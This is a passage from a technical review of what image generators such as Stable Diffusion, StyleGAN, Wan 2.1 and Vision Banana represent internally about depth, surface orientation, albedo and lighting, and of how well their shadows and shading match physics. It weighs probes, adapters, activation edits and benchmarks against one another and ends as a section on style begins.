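To test whether the network uses the information the probes read, Chen and colleagues made five shifted versions of the object's outline for each test picture, moving it 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally. For each version, they generated the picture again from the same noise and prompt, adjusting the activations during the first five steps until the probe's prediction matched the shifted outline. The objects in the new pictures overlapped the shifted outlines with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures.

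They did the same with shifted depth maps during the first three steps. The median error relative to the requested map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 without editing.

A shifted depth map mostly specifies the same scene in a different place, so this experiment tests control over layout as much as control over distance. A smaller experiment separates the two better. The researchers copied an object's shape within the depth map, placed the copy beside the original and gradually increased its depth. A second object appeared in the picture and moved further back with each increase. They also shrank the copy to respect perspective, so its smaller size in the picture may partly reflect their own edit. But in some pictures the distant object also became blurred, as it would in a photograph focused on the foreground, although the depth map didn't specify any blur. These are a few handmade examples,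 without an overall success rate.

### The same question in a video generator

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old U-Net. *DiffusionBrowser* (Hong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studied a diffusion transformer instead, fitting linear probes to Wan 2.1, a video generator with 30 blocks. The study used 1,000 generated videos, with labels for depth, surface orientation and albedo from a network called DiffusionRenderer.

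The probes' accuracy levelled off between steps 5 and 15 of 50 and between blocks 10 and 20. Depth and orientation became readable earlier than the final colours, but became harder to read again in the last block. Hong and colleagues think the last part of the network mainly refines appearance.

At step 5, the probe estimated depth more accurately from the generator's activations than Video Depth Anything, a specialist network, did from the generator's current estimate of the clean video. The specialist's squared error was about 2.4 times as large. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on the same kind of labels used for scoring, while the specialist was given unusually blurry input. Still, the result suggests that the activations contain depth in a more usable form than the unfinished video does.

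Hong and colleagues also built a small nonlinear decoder and adjusted the activations until the decoder's output matched a map they had chosen. In their examples, this changed the colour of a car or the geometry of a scene, while lighting and texture stayed much the same. But a sphere they added at block 20 gradually dissolved during the later steps. They don't give a success rate, so these examples are weaker evidence than the 1,855 edited outlines from Stable Diffusion.

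### One offset for every scene

StyleGAN, a widely studied GAN, allows another method that leaves the weights alone. It first turns its random input into a latent code, a list of numbers that controls every layer. Bhattad and colleagues looked for a fixed offset to this code that would replace any picture with its own depth map:

$$G(w + d_{\text{depth}}) \approx \text{the depth map of } G(w)$$

Here $G(w)$ is the picture that StyleGAN produces from the code $w$. The offset $d_{\text{depth}}$ has to be the same for every picture. The researchers found one offset for each of the four maps, using about 2,000 generated pictures of bedrooms, though 200 were often enough. Each search took less than two minutes on one graphics processor.

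The researchers searched for albedo and shading separately, but multiplying the two maps came close to restoring the original picture. The result was closer than multiplying the maps from the specialist method that had supplied the labels. That is hard to explain if the offsets only produce two vaguely plausible filters. StyleGAN's orientation maps also changed less than those of specialist networks when the researchers relit a scene, which is the better result because lighting doesn't affect which way a surface faces.

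As a control, they searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture and didn't find one, so offsets can't make StyleGAN produce every transformation. However, this swap moves objects across the picture, while a depth map leaves them in place. A better control would be a map that also leaves objects in place but has no physical meaning.

### LoRA adapters across different generators

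Most generators don't have a code that researchers can offset as easily. *Generative Models* therefore uses LoRA adapters, which can be added to almost any network. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each map on two versions of StyleGAN, on Stable Diffusion, and on VQGAN, which generates pictures token by token. The adapters increased the number of weights by 0.17% to 0.57%. With an adapter in place, the network produces the map using the same output layers that normally produce the picture.

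For Stable Diffusion, 250 labelled pictures were enough to produce credible maps of surface orientation, and 4,000 produced the best ones. Stable Diffusion and a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms both produced good maps of depth, surface orientation, albedo and shading. A VQGAN trained on faces produced good maps of albedo and shading, but its maps of depth and orientation were rough.

In the GAN and VQGAN experiments, the same random input produces a picture without the adapter and a map of that picture with it. Stable Diffusion instead received a finished picture and a prompt such as "depth", and returned the map in a single pass. The Stable Diffusion experiment therefore measures how well the network can analyse a picture, which may differ from what it computes while generating one.

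The method failed on StyleGAN-XL when that network had been trained on ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 categories. Depth and orientation showed only vague shapes, and albedo and shading didn't work at all. The same design trained on faces gave good results. The researchers blame the ImageNet version's poor pictures, and they looked for a general link between picture quality and the quality of the maps. Three generators trained on the same collection of faces gave these results, where lower numbers are better throughout:

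| Generator | Distance from real pictures (FID) | Orientation error | Depth error | Albedo error | Shading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 9.6 | 20.0° | 0.182 | 0.0345 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN-v2 | 3.62 | 16.9° | 0.153 | 0.0283 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.19 | 15.3° | 0.134 | 0.0287 | 0.0125 |

Across three networks, orientation and depth estimates get better as image quality improves, but shading estimates get slightly worse. Three networks with different designs can't establish much of a trend. Stable Diffusion versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 make a better comparison because they share a design, and the versions that generated better images also gave better orientation maps.

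### Training a generator to draw maps on request

Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, used a more intrusive method, instruction tuning. They created Vision Banana by training Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro further on its original data mixed with a small share of vision tasks, so that it would draw a map when prompted to.

The maps arrive as ordinary coloured pictures, so the researchers needed colour codes that a program could reverse. Orientation is easy, because an arrow has three components and a colour has three channels. Surfaces facing the camera become light blue, and those facing up become light green. For depth, the code first squeezes a distance of $d$ metres into a number between 0 and 1:

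$$f(d) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2}$$

A surface one metre away gets a depth value of 0.17, one at ten metres gets 0.75 and one at a hundred metres gets 0.99, so the nearest ten metres take up three quarters of the scale. Each value then corresponds to a point on a path through the colours from black to white.

A common depth score is the percentage of pixels where the estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the measured distance. For a surface four metres away, any estimate between 3.2 and 5 metres counts as correct. Vision Banana averaged 92.9% on four datasets, against 91.8% for the specialist network Depth Anything 3. Its average over six datasets was 88.2%, pulled down by a score of 64.3% on one set of street scenes. For surface orientation, its mean error on four datasets was 18.9°, compared with 19.6° for Lotus-2, a specialist built from an image generator. All of Vision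 Banana's depth examples came from computer-rendered scenes. People still liked its ordinary pictures about as much as the original generator's.

Google hasn't released the model or its data. In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to FLUX.2 Klein, an open generator, using only public data. Their larger version, with 9 billion weights, scored 97.4% for depth and 19.9° for orientation on NYUv2, a standard set of indoor photographs. A version also trained on some of the benchmarks' training pictures reached 99.0% and 13.5°.

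The depth figures look better than Vision Banana's 94.8% on the same photographs, but they come from an easier test. Jadon and colleagues rescaled and shifted each estimated map to fit the measured one before scoring it, whereas Vision Banana had to estimate the distance in metres.

### From "readable" to "represented"

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had internal representations for understanding pictures, which "only needed to be unlocked". For depth, getting from a good readout to a representation that the generator uses takes four premises:

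1. The readout gives the right depth for pictures that it hasn't trained on.
2. The information comes from the generator's original training to make pictures, rather than from the training of the readout.
3. The readout tracks distance itself, rather than things that usually go with distance.
4. The generator uses the information when it draws.

Every study described here supports the premise about new pictures, at least for some generators.

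The premise about distance itself is harder to establish. Sky is far away, a floor recedes towards the horizon, and the face in a portrait is usually the nearest thing, so a probe that combined signals for "sky", "floor" and "face" could score well without any general measure of distance. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Chen and colleagues, who placed an object at several depths, changing its distance while keeping it the same kind of object. A more demanding test, which none of these studies reports, would use scenes that break the usual pattern, such as a nearby wall with a painting of the sky on it.

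Only interventions can show that the generator uses the information. Those on Stable Diffusion are the best available, and those on Wan 2.1 are promising. *Generative Models* acknowledges that how generators use what the adapters recover is still unclear. The paper also tests the same kind of adapter in DINOv2, a vision model that doesn't generate images. On real photographs, DINOv2's mean orientation error was 19.7°, slightly better than Stable Diffusion's 20.3°. A network can evidently contain the information needed for a good orientation map without using it to generate images.

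### Reading a property or teaching it

The remaining premise, about where the information comes from, is the most open to challenge, because a generator that draws good depth maps after extra training may have learned about depth during that training. Defenders of the readouts can point to random-network controls, the small number of labels and the interventions.

When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion random weights and trained the same adapter on it, they got no usable orientation maps, so the adapter can't produce them alone. But the original network might have supplied only simpler features, such as edges and object outlines, from which an adapter could quickly learn to build an orientation map that the network didn't already contain.

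The small number of labels is also less impressive than it sounds. A labelled picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains about 262,000 labels, so 250 of them contain 65 million, even if neighbouring pixels are nearly alike. The experiments with different numbers of pictures are more revealing. These are the mean orientation errors on real photographs for three methods applied to Stable Diffusion:

| Labelled pictures | Linear probe | LoRA adapter | Training all the weights |
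|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1° | 27.7° | 34.4° |
| 1,000 | 28.5° | 22.2° | 25.2° |
| 4,000 | 28.5° | 20.3° | 28.0° |
| 16,000 | 28.2° | 21.3° | 27.4° |

The probe stays at about 28° however many labels it gets, as expected of a tool that can do little except read. The adapter is barely better with 250 pictures and has a large advantage only with 1,000 or more. The researchers suggest that information about orientation is spread through the network, so a probe on a single layer can't collect it. But the adapter may equally have learned something from the extra labels, and these figures fit both explanations.

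Open Vision Banana relies much more on teaching the generator. Its smaller training set has 2.1 million pairs across all its tasks, and the tuning changes every weight in the transformer. In a scaled-down experiment, Jadon and colleagues tuned only the last four of the 24 blocks and the output layers, and got a mean orientation error of 35.2°. Tuning the whole transformer cut the error to 18.9°. If the generator's middle blocks held a finished orientation map, we might expect tuning the last few blocks to be enough. But depth and orientation were harder to read in the last block of Wan 2.1, so the last few blocks may come too late to recover such a map.

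The tuning changed the network's internal representations as well as the form of its answers. Jadon and colleagues used activations from the 4-billion-weight model to match the same physical points across different views of a room. The score rose from 27.6 before tuning to 40.7 afterwards, although the model had never trained on matching. So the activations of a tuned generator are poor evidence about what the original represented. However, geometry apparently needed a smaller change than labelling the regions of a picture did. LoRA adapters, a more limited form of tuning, matched full tuning on this model for depth and orientation but fell about 12 points short at labelling.

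### Asking without any extra training

Testing a generator without further training is the most direct way to rule out the possibility that the training taught it to estimate depth. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) prompted existing generators for a greyscale depth map in which brighter means closer. On NYUv2, Nano Banana Pro's estimates were off by 12.3% on average, compared with the 8.1% reported for Vision Banana and 4.5% for the specialist Depth Anything V2.

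The comparison with Vision Banana is rough because Di and colleagues tested a sample of 500 photographs and rescaled each depth map to fit the measured one. Nano Banana Pro still did worse, even though the rescaling should favour it. The generator could evidently estimate depth before Gabeur and colleagues tuned it, but the tuning also made it much more accurate, so "unlocked" describes only part of the tuning's effect.

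None of the generators could map surface orientation reliably, and some maps that looked convincing showed the wrong directions. Di and colleagues suggest that the generators may not have followed the colour code, or may have seen too few orientation maps in training. Jadon and colleagues list two other studies in which an unmodified Qwen-Image-Edit kept errors to about 20° on NYUv2, once the scoring had corrected for the model's choice of axes. This suggests that the colour code is at least part of the problem.

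Even this method can't guarantee that the generator learned depth only by making pictures. Qwen-Edit-2511 was the best generator in the depth test, with an error of 5.6%, but its developers had included depth maps in its training data. Nobody outside Google can check whether the same is true of Nano Banana Pro. Failures are also hard to interpret. A compressed version of FLUX.2-dev, a relative of the generator behind Open Vision Banana, produced no valid depth maps, but it may just not have followed the instruction.

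The depth result for Stable Diffusion 1.4 holds up best against the objection. The generator was trained without explicit depth information, a probe with 1,280 weights can't learn much by itself, the random copy scored far worse, and editing the activations changed the pictures as intended. The StyleGAN offsets are the next most convincing because they change none of the generator's weights, but they lack a good control. The adapters show that several generators can produce all four maps with little modification, which is a weaker claim than that they already contain the maps. Vision Banana and its open counterpart show that learning to generate pictures prepares a model very well for estimating depth and orientation.

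### Labels from other networks

Most of the labels in the probe, offset and adapter studies came from other networks, so the scores often measure agreement with those networks. StyleGAN's depth maps matched one specialist network's labels better than four other specialist networks did, but this may be partly because the researchers had chosen the offset to match those same labels.

On one collection of real photographs with measured geometry, Stable Diffusion's adapter had a median orientation error of 12.5°, compared with 13.4° for Omnidata, the network that had supplied its labels. An adapter that only copied Omnidata shouldn't do better than it, but this one had trained on other photographs from the same collection. Its mean error was also higher than Omnidata's (20.3° against 18.9°), so it made some larger mistakes. Vision Banana and Open Vision Banana were also tested against measured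 distances, which makes their scores more trustworthy as measures of accuracy, though not necessarily as evidence about the original generators.

Albedo and shading have no such check in these studies, because measured maps of them are hard to find. If the labelling method mistakes a shadow on the floor for dark paint, an adapter that repeats the mistake gets a good score. Hong and colleagues did change the albedo of a car and got a car of a different colour, but none of the studies changed a representation of shading to see whether the lighting in the picture changed too.

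## Lighting: where the model handles it and whether it gets it right

In a living room with one lamp, "lighting" could mean four things. The first is the light source, which is the lamp. The second is illumination, the light that reaches each surface. It has a direction, a colour and a strength, and it is strong on the wall beside the lamp and weak in the far corner. The third is a cast shadow, such as the dark area behind a chair that blocks the lamp. The fourth is atmosphere, as in the prompt "moody lighting", which a generator can produce with dark colours and high contrast wherever the lamp is.

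A generator can get one of these right and another wrong. It might draw a glowing lampshade that doesn't brighten anything around it, or a correctly shaded chair whose shadow points towards the lamp.

### What brightness can't reveal

Under a single light, the shading on a matt surface depends on the light's strength and direction, so the earlier formula for brightness becomes:

$$I = A \times L \times \max(0,\ n \cdot l)$$

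Here $A$ is the albedo, $L$ is the strength of the light, $n$ is the direction the surface faces and $l$ is the direction towards the light. The product $n \cdot l$ is 1 where the surface faces the light, 0.5 where it is turned 60° away, and 0 at 90°.

A grey ball with an albedo of 0.4, in light of strength 0.5, has a brightness of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 at its brightest point. A darker ball with an albedo of 0.2, in light twice as strong, has the same brightness there, because 0.2 × 1.0 is also 0.2. At a point 60° round from the brightest one, both balls have a brightness of 0.1. The two balls match everywhere, so nobody can work out the strength of the light from a picture of the ball alone.

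The direction of the light is easier to measure, because the brightest point faces the light whatever the albedo. Colour is ambiguous, like strength, because an orange tint can come from orange paint or an orange bulb. A test with a plain ball can therefore measure the light's direction, and its colour if the ball is known to be grey, but not its strength.

### Relighting rooms with a GAN

The first attempts to control light inside a generator used GANs. *UniLight* (Zhang, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that relit pictures by editing the latent code of StyleGAN, the GAN whose offsets also produce depth and albedo maps. In 2023, for example, Anand Bhattad and David Forsyth got StyleGAN to produce scenes under new lighting.

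A direction in the code that switches on a bedside lamp might be a lighting unit, or it might only make lampshades glow. To count as a lighting unit, it would also have to brighten the wall behind the lamp, darken the floor on the far side of the bed, and work in other rooms, such as kitchens. Zhang and colleagues point out that people still have to label such directions by hand after a search finds them. A search through bedroom images may well return a direction that combines lamplight with dark windows, because the two occur together at night.

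### Copying one lighting onto another

*PractiLight* gives the most direct evidence of where diffusion models handle lighting. The researchers took 100 pairs of pictures, each pair showing one scene under two lights. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising backwards on both pictures to find the noise from which the network would redraw them. Then they redrew the first picture, and at every denoising step they replaced the activations of one type of layer with those from the second picture. They used three image-similarity networks to compare the result with the second picture.

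Copying the self-attention layers brought the result closest to the second picture on all three measures. Among these, the layers in the enlarging half of the U-Net worked best. Cross-attention, which links the picture to the prompt, seems to matter less. Training the relighting adapter on cross-attention layers as well doubled the number of weights but left performance about the same.

The copying test identifies layers with enough information and influence to change the lighting, but it can't establish that those layers keep light separate from everything else. The two pictures differ only in their light, so any layer that carries over the whole second picture will score well. Even copying the finished picture would get a perfect score, though it doesn't isolate light at all. Copying activations from a different room with the lamp on the same side would be a better test of whether a layer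 keeps light separate.

The relighting experiments suggest that the separation is poor. The adapter produces a map of the light that reaches each surface directly from the source, before any bounces. The researchers trained it on 4,000 computer-rendered rooms containing a few spheres, cubes and boxes and one lamp. To relight a picture, they compare the adapter's map $\hat I_g$ with the map they want, $I_c$, and adjust the noise estimate to bring the two closer:

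$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \hat\epsilon + \gamma_t\,\frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat I_g - I_c \rVert^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is the change to the unfinished picture that would increase the mismatch fastest, and $\gamma_t$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment alone damaged the scene's structure and style as well as changing its light, so the researchers had to preserve the scene with an edge map and self-attention queries copied from the original. Without the copied queries, one measure of the picture's drift from the original rose from 0.14 to 0.24.

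With those supports, the method works well. In a study, 44 people compared its relighting with that of IC-Light, a specialist system trained on about 10 million images, and preferred the method's in 67% of their answers. As with the adapters for depth, it's unclear how much of that ability the original network already had. The method still adds shadows more easily than it removes them, and it can't handle coloured light. The researchers think that would need much more data, because the adapter would have to separate the light's colour from the surface's.

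### A unit for light, or a relation between pixels?

*PractiLight* also looked at which parts of a picture exchange information. It took a pixel that reflects something, such as a spot lit by a lamp, and measured how much attention that pixel gave to the source. Early in denoising, at step 900 of 1,000 on the noise scale, the pixel attended to the lamp or to the object it reflected. By step 100 it attended to areas with similar content instead. The shift happened over roughly the first half of the process. For example, a patch of lit table might first take in information from the lamp and later from other patches of wood.

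The published illustration covers only two scenes, though the researchers say they saw the same behaviour in others. That behaviour also fits their experience with relighting. Steering worked when they applied it between 5% and 50% of the way through denoising. When it continued past halfway, the lighting map began to blend into the picture like a double exposure.

An attention weight belongs to a pair of positions, here the lamp and the spot on the table. If the lamp moves to the other side of the room, thousands of these weights change. The network could use them to get every highlight and shadow roughly right without any single neuron or direction for "light from the left". Lighting would then be quite different from a style, which Tinaz and colleagues could change by adding one vector everywhere.

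A network could both pass information between pixels and keep a summary of the result. Some attention heads matter more for light than others, which hints at specialisation, and *PractiLight* suggests trying to control light through those heads directly. But a head is a large component that processes a whole picture, and one with a role in lighting may have other roles too.

There is a little evidence from FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer. Researchers gave it the prompt "A lamp shining light on a toy ball on a wooden table" and marked the image patches that attended to the word "light". These clustered around the lamp. The researchers then marked the patches that attended to those patches, and did this once more. The marked area spread from the lamp across the scene, much as light would.

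The picture is striking, but it is only one example. The marked area could also spread because patches often attend to their neighbours and to patches that look similar. An easy check would be to start from the word "ball" instead. If attention spread from the ball in the same way, the pattern would have little to do with light.

### Why sparse autoencoders might miss it

Sparse autoencoders have found features for objects, colours, textures and styles in image generators, so light direction seems an obvious thing to look for. But the two most systematic tests of edits, by Surkov et al. and Xu et al., had no category for it, so either study's list could include a lighting feature that no one noticed.

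The method is also poorly suited to lighting, because it assumes that most concepts are absent most of the time. That is reasonable for an object such as a pretzel, but lighting is present at nearly every position in nearly every picture. An autoencoder that can use only a few features at once may therefore combine lighting with other concepts, using one feature for a sunlit wall and another for a wall in shade.

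Naming the feature would also be a problem. Xu and colleagues match features to words using SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, and such networks can be poor at recognising light. Zhang and colleagues tested several on 603 scenes with written descriptions of their lighting. CLIP had to match pictures to descriptions and descriptions to pictures. It ranked the correct match first 2.6% of the time, and the median rank of the correct match was 72. Random guessing would give a median rank of about 302, so CLIP picks up a little about light.

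A network that Zhang and colleagues trained specifically on lighting put the correct match first 25% of the time. The comparison favours it, because its average includes easier tasks, such as matching a picture with a panorama of the light around it. Its score fell to 10% when they left out the part of its training in which it had to predict how light is distributed around the scene. Matching pictures with descriptions of their light, even carefully written ones, apparently isn't a very good way to learn where the light comes from. Zhang and colleagues didn't test SigLIP 2, but a text search for "lit from the left" could easily fail even if the feature existed.

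### Painting grey spheres into real rooms

The output is easier to test than the activations. A ball is useful for this because its surface faces every direction that the camera can see. *DiffusionLight-Turbo* (2025) uses a diffusion model to paint a chrome ball into a photograph, then estimates the scene's lighting from the reflections. Getting a usable ball takes some care. In the paper's comparisons, one method distorted the ball, and DALL·E 2 often filled in the original content instead of adding a ball.

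In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test 16 image generators. They used photographs of about 1,000 indoor scenes, with many flash directions per scene. Every scene contained a real grey ball and a real chrome one. The researchers covered both balls with flat grey discs and asked the generators to paint matt grey spheres over the discs, shaded to match the light in the room. After removing unsuitable photographs, they had 23,023 with a known light direction.

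To measure a painted sphere, a program renders a sphere of its own and adjusts the material and the light until the two match pixel by pixel. The score is the angle between the fitted direction $\hat l$ and the true direction $l$:

$$\text{error} = \arccos(\hat l \cdot l)$$

For a lamp two metres away, an 11° error moves its apparent position by about 40 centimetres, and a 35° error by about 1.2 metres. The table lists some of the models, including the two best and the three worst. The last column gives the number of measurable spheres the researchers got per 100 pictures.

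| Model | Released | Weights (billions) | Median direction error | Measurable spheres per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill | November 2024 | 11.9 | 11.38° | 94 |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6.2 | 11.92° | 97 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9.1 | 15.68° | 99 |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32.2 | 15.80° | 97 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 3.9 | 16.74° | 75 |
| HiDream | July 2025 | 17.1 | 24.77° | 50 |
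| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 17.4 | 28.17° | 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 8.1 | 34.84° | 39 |

Newer models weren't better. FLUX.1 Fill, released in November 2024, beat every later model tested, including three of its own successors. Larger models weren't necessarily better either, as the 32-billion-weight version of FLUX.2 did slightly worse than the 9-billion-weight version. Google's Nano Banana models were the best of the closed systems but fell slightly behind the best open ones. Giroux and colleagues conclude that developers don't train for accurate light, so any accuracy a model has is a by-product of other training.

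The fitting program had a median error of 2.55° on rendered spheres with known lights. On photographs of the real grey balls, its results differed by 9.35° from those of a second method based on the ball's highlight. If the true measurement error is close to 9°, the best models may be nearly as accurate as this test can detect. The gap between them and Stable Diffusion 3.5 is too large for measurement error to explain. It may be an underestimate, because the weakest models often failed to produce a usable sphere and the median excludes these failures.

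The prompt could also have been at fault, so the researchers tried three other wordings on four of the models. None significantly changed the accuracy of the light's direction. When the researchers specified the sphere's albedo, the models hardly changed its brightness. The ambiguity of the two grey balls therefore arises in practice, which is why the benchmark leaves out the strength of the light.

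### Frontal light and two spheres at once

Leaving out the three worst models, the median error was about 11.5° for light from the front and 12° for light from above. It rose to between 20° and 23° for light from the sides, and to 42° for light from above and behind. The models painted spheres as if the light were closer to the camera's direction than it really was. On average, when the painted light was 20° to one side, the real light was about 36° to the side. Some models, including Nano Banana 2, hardly ever painted the light more than 30° to the side, however far round the real light was.

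The models picked up the light's direction from the rest of the room but underestimated how far to the side the light was. If they had simply painted every sphere as if it were lit from the front, they would have missed the direction of side light by roughly 45° or more, about twice their actual error.

The models may be copying the look of whatever is next to the sphere, which Giroux and colleagues call local harmonisation. This probably explains much of their success with colour. All 16 had median colour errors below the level at which people see two clearly different colours. Hunyuan 2.1 was among the best at colour but the second worst at direction, so a model can tint a sphere correctly without correctly estimating the light's direction.

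To test light direction, the researchers used the two spheres in every picture. Light from a nearby source reaches two places in a room from different angles, so they compared the angle between the light directions on the painted spheres with the angle between the real ones. The median discrepancy was 5° or less for 12 of the 16 models and below 14° for all of them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 exaggerated the difference between the two directions, while Stable Diffusion 2.0 lit both spheres too much alike. Giroux and colleagues suspect that the models' architectures explain these errors. Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses attention only on coarse grids, which favours one lighting estimate for the whole scene. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, any patch can attend to any other, but nothing keeps those links physically correct.

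They take the result as proof of more than local harmonisation. I think that's too strong for most models, because the comparison doesn't test whether either direction is right. If the real directions are 20° and 35° to the left and the painted ones are 50° and 65°, both pairs differ by 15°, so the discrepancy is zero. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in the median. Still, if a generator's lighting didn't depend on the sphere's position, it would be unlikely to vary by about the right amount, so the result adds some evidence to the direction scores.

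### Impossible shadows in 2022 and 2023

Earlier studies looked at shadows in pictures that generators had made from scratch. Under a single light, lines drawn from each shadow corner through the object corner that casts it should all meet at one point when extended. That point is the position of the light in the plane of the picture. The rule holds for a desk lamp as well as the sun, and for shadows on any surface.

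Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied it to OpenAI's generator DALL·E 2. The prompt described three cubes on a sidewalk on a sunny day. In all 25 pictures, the lines failed to meet at one point, although most of the shadows looked fine at a glance. When the prompt described a cloudy day, the example pictures correctly had no crisp shadows.

The same generator had similar trouble with perspective. In 25 pictures of kitchens, the lines between floor tiles converged to within a few pixels, but the countertop edges converged at a point incompatible with the floor. The generator did much worse with mirrors. In 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection, the reflection plainly didn't belong to the scene. Farid concluded that the shadows and perspective were usually right locally but wrong globally. A companion paper, *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint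 by Text* (2022), examined the shading on spheres in DALL·E 2's pictures. According to Giroux and colleagues, it found lighting broadly like that in real photographs, with noticeable deviations when a picture contained several spheres.

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues automated this kind of check. They trained three classifiers to distinguish generated pictures from photographs. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines, and the third only a map of the perspective. They tested the classifiers on pictures that an ordinary pixel-based classifier had misclassified or had difficulty with. The three scored between 0.72 and 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The generated pictures used for training all came from Kandinsky, but the classifiers also worked on pictures from several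 other generators, including DALL·E 3.

These scores don't measure physical errors directly, because a classifier can use any difference between real and generated pictures. Generated rooms might have more or fewer shadows than real ones, for example. Sarkar and colleagues found that such simple statistics helped identify generated pictures, though less than their classifiers did.

*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same problem in models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers trained one of these, LLaVA, to name the physical error in a rendered scene, such as a missing reflection or a shadow in the wrong direction. It scored 64.0% on new scenes but 40.8% when the researchers produced the same kinds of error by a different method. The model had partly learned to recognize how the errors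 were made rather than the physics they violated.

### Drawing the missing shadow

*Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada et al., 2026) compares how image generators and vision-language models handle shadows. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. The paper uses a benchmark called ShadowBench, built from 458 photographs of real scenes with an object in them. For each scene, the researchers made one version with the object's true shadow, one without the shadow, and one with the object and its shadow mirrored, so that the shadow usually doesn't match the light in the rest of the scene.

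The models had to identify the direction of a visible shadow, infer the direction of a missing one, and choose which of two pictures had the correct shadow. The possible answers in the first two tasks were left, right and down. The table gives average scores for 19 open models.

| Task | Chance | Model alone | With a generator's help | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a visible shadow | 33.3% | 61.2% | – | 93.2% |
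| Infer a missing shadow | 33.3% | 35.6% | 58.9% | 85.7% |
| Pick the correct shadow | 50.0% | 51.4% | 73.5% | 90.9% |

Without the shadow, most models gave the same answer for nearly every scene, usually "right". Prompting them to reason step by step raised the average score by 0.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as available in June 2026, scored highest on scenes without the shadow, at 50.8%.

To get help from the image generator FLUX.1 Kontext, the vision-language model writes an instruction to add a shadow, without specifying the direction. The generator draws the shadow, and the vision-language model reads the direction from the new picture. To pick the correct shadow from a pair, it chooses the one that matches the drawing. All 19 vision-language models improved at inferring the direction, and Gemma 4 31B went from 42.0% to 79.7%.

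Morita and colleagues tested whether the extra step helps merely by turning a hard question into an easy one. They controlled which direction went into the procedure. Accuracy was at chance (30.7%) with a random direction, 67.9% with the true direction and 65.0% with the direction FLUX generated. So the useful information came from the generator, and most of the remaining errors came from misreading its drawings. Three people who judged the drawings without knowing the answers found the shadow in the right direction in 85.9% of scenes, about as often as people infer the direction correctly themselves. Three other generators also did far better than chance.

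The task is easier than it may seem, because the researchers removed the shadow but left the shading on the object. A vase that is bright on its left side needs a shadow on its right, and a generator can learn that from images of vases alone, without using the window that lights the scene. Replacing the object with an evenly lit one would force the generator to rely on the rest of the scene.

### Physics, or a sense of what looks right?

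Generators do nearly as well as people on ShadowBench, while *Shedding Light* finds typical errors of 11° to 35°. These results are compatible, because a generator that misplaces the light by 16° will still usually choose correctly between left, right and down. Generators evidently get the light's direction roughly right, so the disagreement is over what kind of knowledge this involves.

Image generators may have learned something like a physical model, in which a light has a definite place in the scene and determines the shading. The pixels that attend to a lamp early in denoising and the two spheres that differ by about the right amount both fit this idea. But a physical model shouldn't work well for light from the front and badly for light from above and behind. It also ought to keep the shadows of three cubes consistent with each other, which DALL·E 2 couldn't do. Neither *Shedding Light*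 nor ShadowBench repeats that test on newer generators.

Giroux and colleagues prefer another explanation, that generators learn to make light that looks right to people. In the experiments they cite, viewers began to notice that an object was lit from the wrong direction only when the error reached about 30° to 40°. The errors for most of the painted spheres were within that limit. People don't complain about errors they can't see, which would explain why lighting hasn't improved while the pictures have become more realistic in other ways. The thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from a small number of scenes with different objects and materials.

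This explanation has a gap. Training a network to remove noise doesn't involve asking people what looks right, and the light in the photographs it learns from is physically correct. Human taste can influence the network through the choice of training pictures and through later tuning on people's preferences, but none of these studies measured the effect of either.

A simpler explanation is how the training loss weights errors. A slightly misplaced highlight on a small ball changes a few pixels by a small amount, so correcting it hardly reduces the loss. Getting the general direction of the light right affects the whole picture and reduces the loss much more. A network trained this way would learn many regularities about how lamps, walls and shadows go together, but training would do little to make them agree exactly. The bias towards frontal light could also come from training if most training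 pictures have the light near the camera, but nobody has counted how many do.

A room with two lamps of different colours would be a harder test. Each object should have two shadows, each tinted by the lamp that still reaches it. Such scenes are rare enough that training on images of ordinary rooms wouldn't help a model much. *Shedding Light* covers only indoor scenes with one dominant light, and ShadowBench tests only the direction of a single shadow.

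## Style and its separation from content

Style is how somebody makes a picture, and content is what the picture shows. A deep shadow on one side of a painted face is part of the content if it is there because a single lamp stood in the room, but part of the style if it is there because the painter lit every face that way.

Studies of generators use "style" to mean three different things, often without specifying which: whatever is associated with an artist's name, such as Monet; a period or movement, such as the Baroque or Impressionism; or visible properties, such as short brushstrokes and a pale palette. A network could link the name "Monet" to garden ponds but fail to produce his brushwork. It could also produce the brushwork without linking it to any name.

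Art history has no agreed theory of how style arises or why it changes, according to *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues, 2018). *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines style as the global characteristics that people identify with an artist or movement, including colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. In practice, the paper counts two pictures as a match if the same artist made both.

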